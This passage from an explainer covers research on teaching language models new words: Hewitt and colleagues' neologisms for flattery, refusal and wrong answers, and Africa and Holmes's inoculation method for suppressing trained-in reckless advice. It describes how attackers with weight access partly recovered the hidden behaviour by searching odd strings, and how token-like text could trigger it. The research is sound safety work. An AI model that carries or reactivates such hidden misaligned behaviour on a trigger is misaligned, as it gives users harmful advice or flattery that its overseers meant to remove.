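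Longer definitions did much better, producing 83% of the intended change on average. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma a set of questions about each word and had Gemini summarise the replies into a definition. But the replies could also show the behaviour, for example by being flattering or very short, so Gemini may have described that behaviour rather than Gemma's explanation of the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for using "like" often. A plug-in test can therefore confirm that a definition works without showing that the model could explain the word itself.

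People chose nearly all the concepts in these experiments, including brevity, flattery, refusal and wrong answers. The method therefore mostly teaches human categories to a model, which is the reverse of what Schut and colleagues tried to do. The main exception is a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. The examples for this word came from Gemini's own probabilities, much as AlphaZero's contrasts came from its own search. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when Hewitt and colleagues used the new word, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt. People can define this category but could hardly apply it by reading the answers, and nobody tried to teach it to them.

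### What researchers have done with new words since

Later work has mostly used new words to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) compares this approach with training the model further. Africa and Holmes (2026) use new words for safety in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

Developers sometimes have to train a model on data that contains bad behaviour, such as reckless advice about extreme sports. One remedy is to put an instruction like "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" before each bad example. The model then associates the recklessness with the instruction and shows much less of it without the instruction. But users can type the instruction and bring the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes first train a new token to mean the bad behaviour, then use it in place of the instruction and delete it before release.

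With the sports data and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after the older method and 0.1% after the new one. The new method failed for flattering agreement and harassment. On two other models, attackers with access to the weights could recover part of the behaviour by searching for strange strings of text.

People chose the behaviour here too, and they could describe it in English. Yet on the sports and financial advice tasks, Africa and Holmes typed 21 prompts, including descriptions and translations, and none did much to bring the behaviour back. When they skipped the step that gives the token its meaning and left it as a copy of the word "thing", typed text that resembled the token could trigger the behaviour. A trained word and its English description can therefore have quite different effects on a model, even when people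 would say they mean the same.
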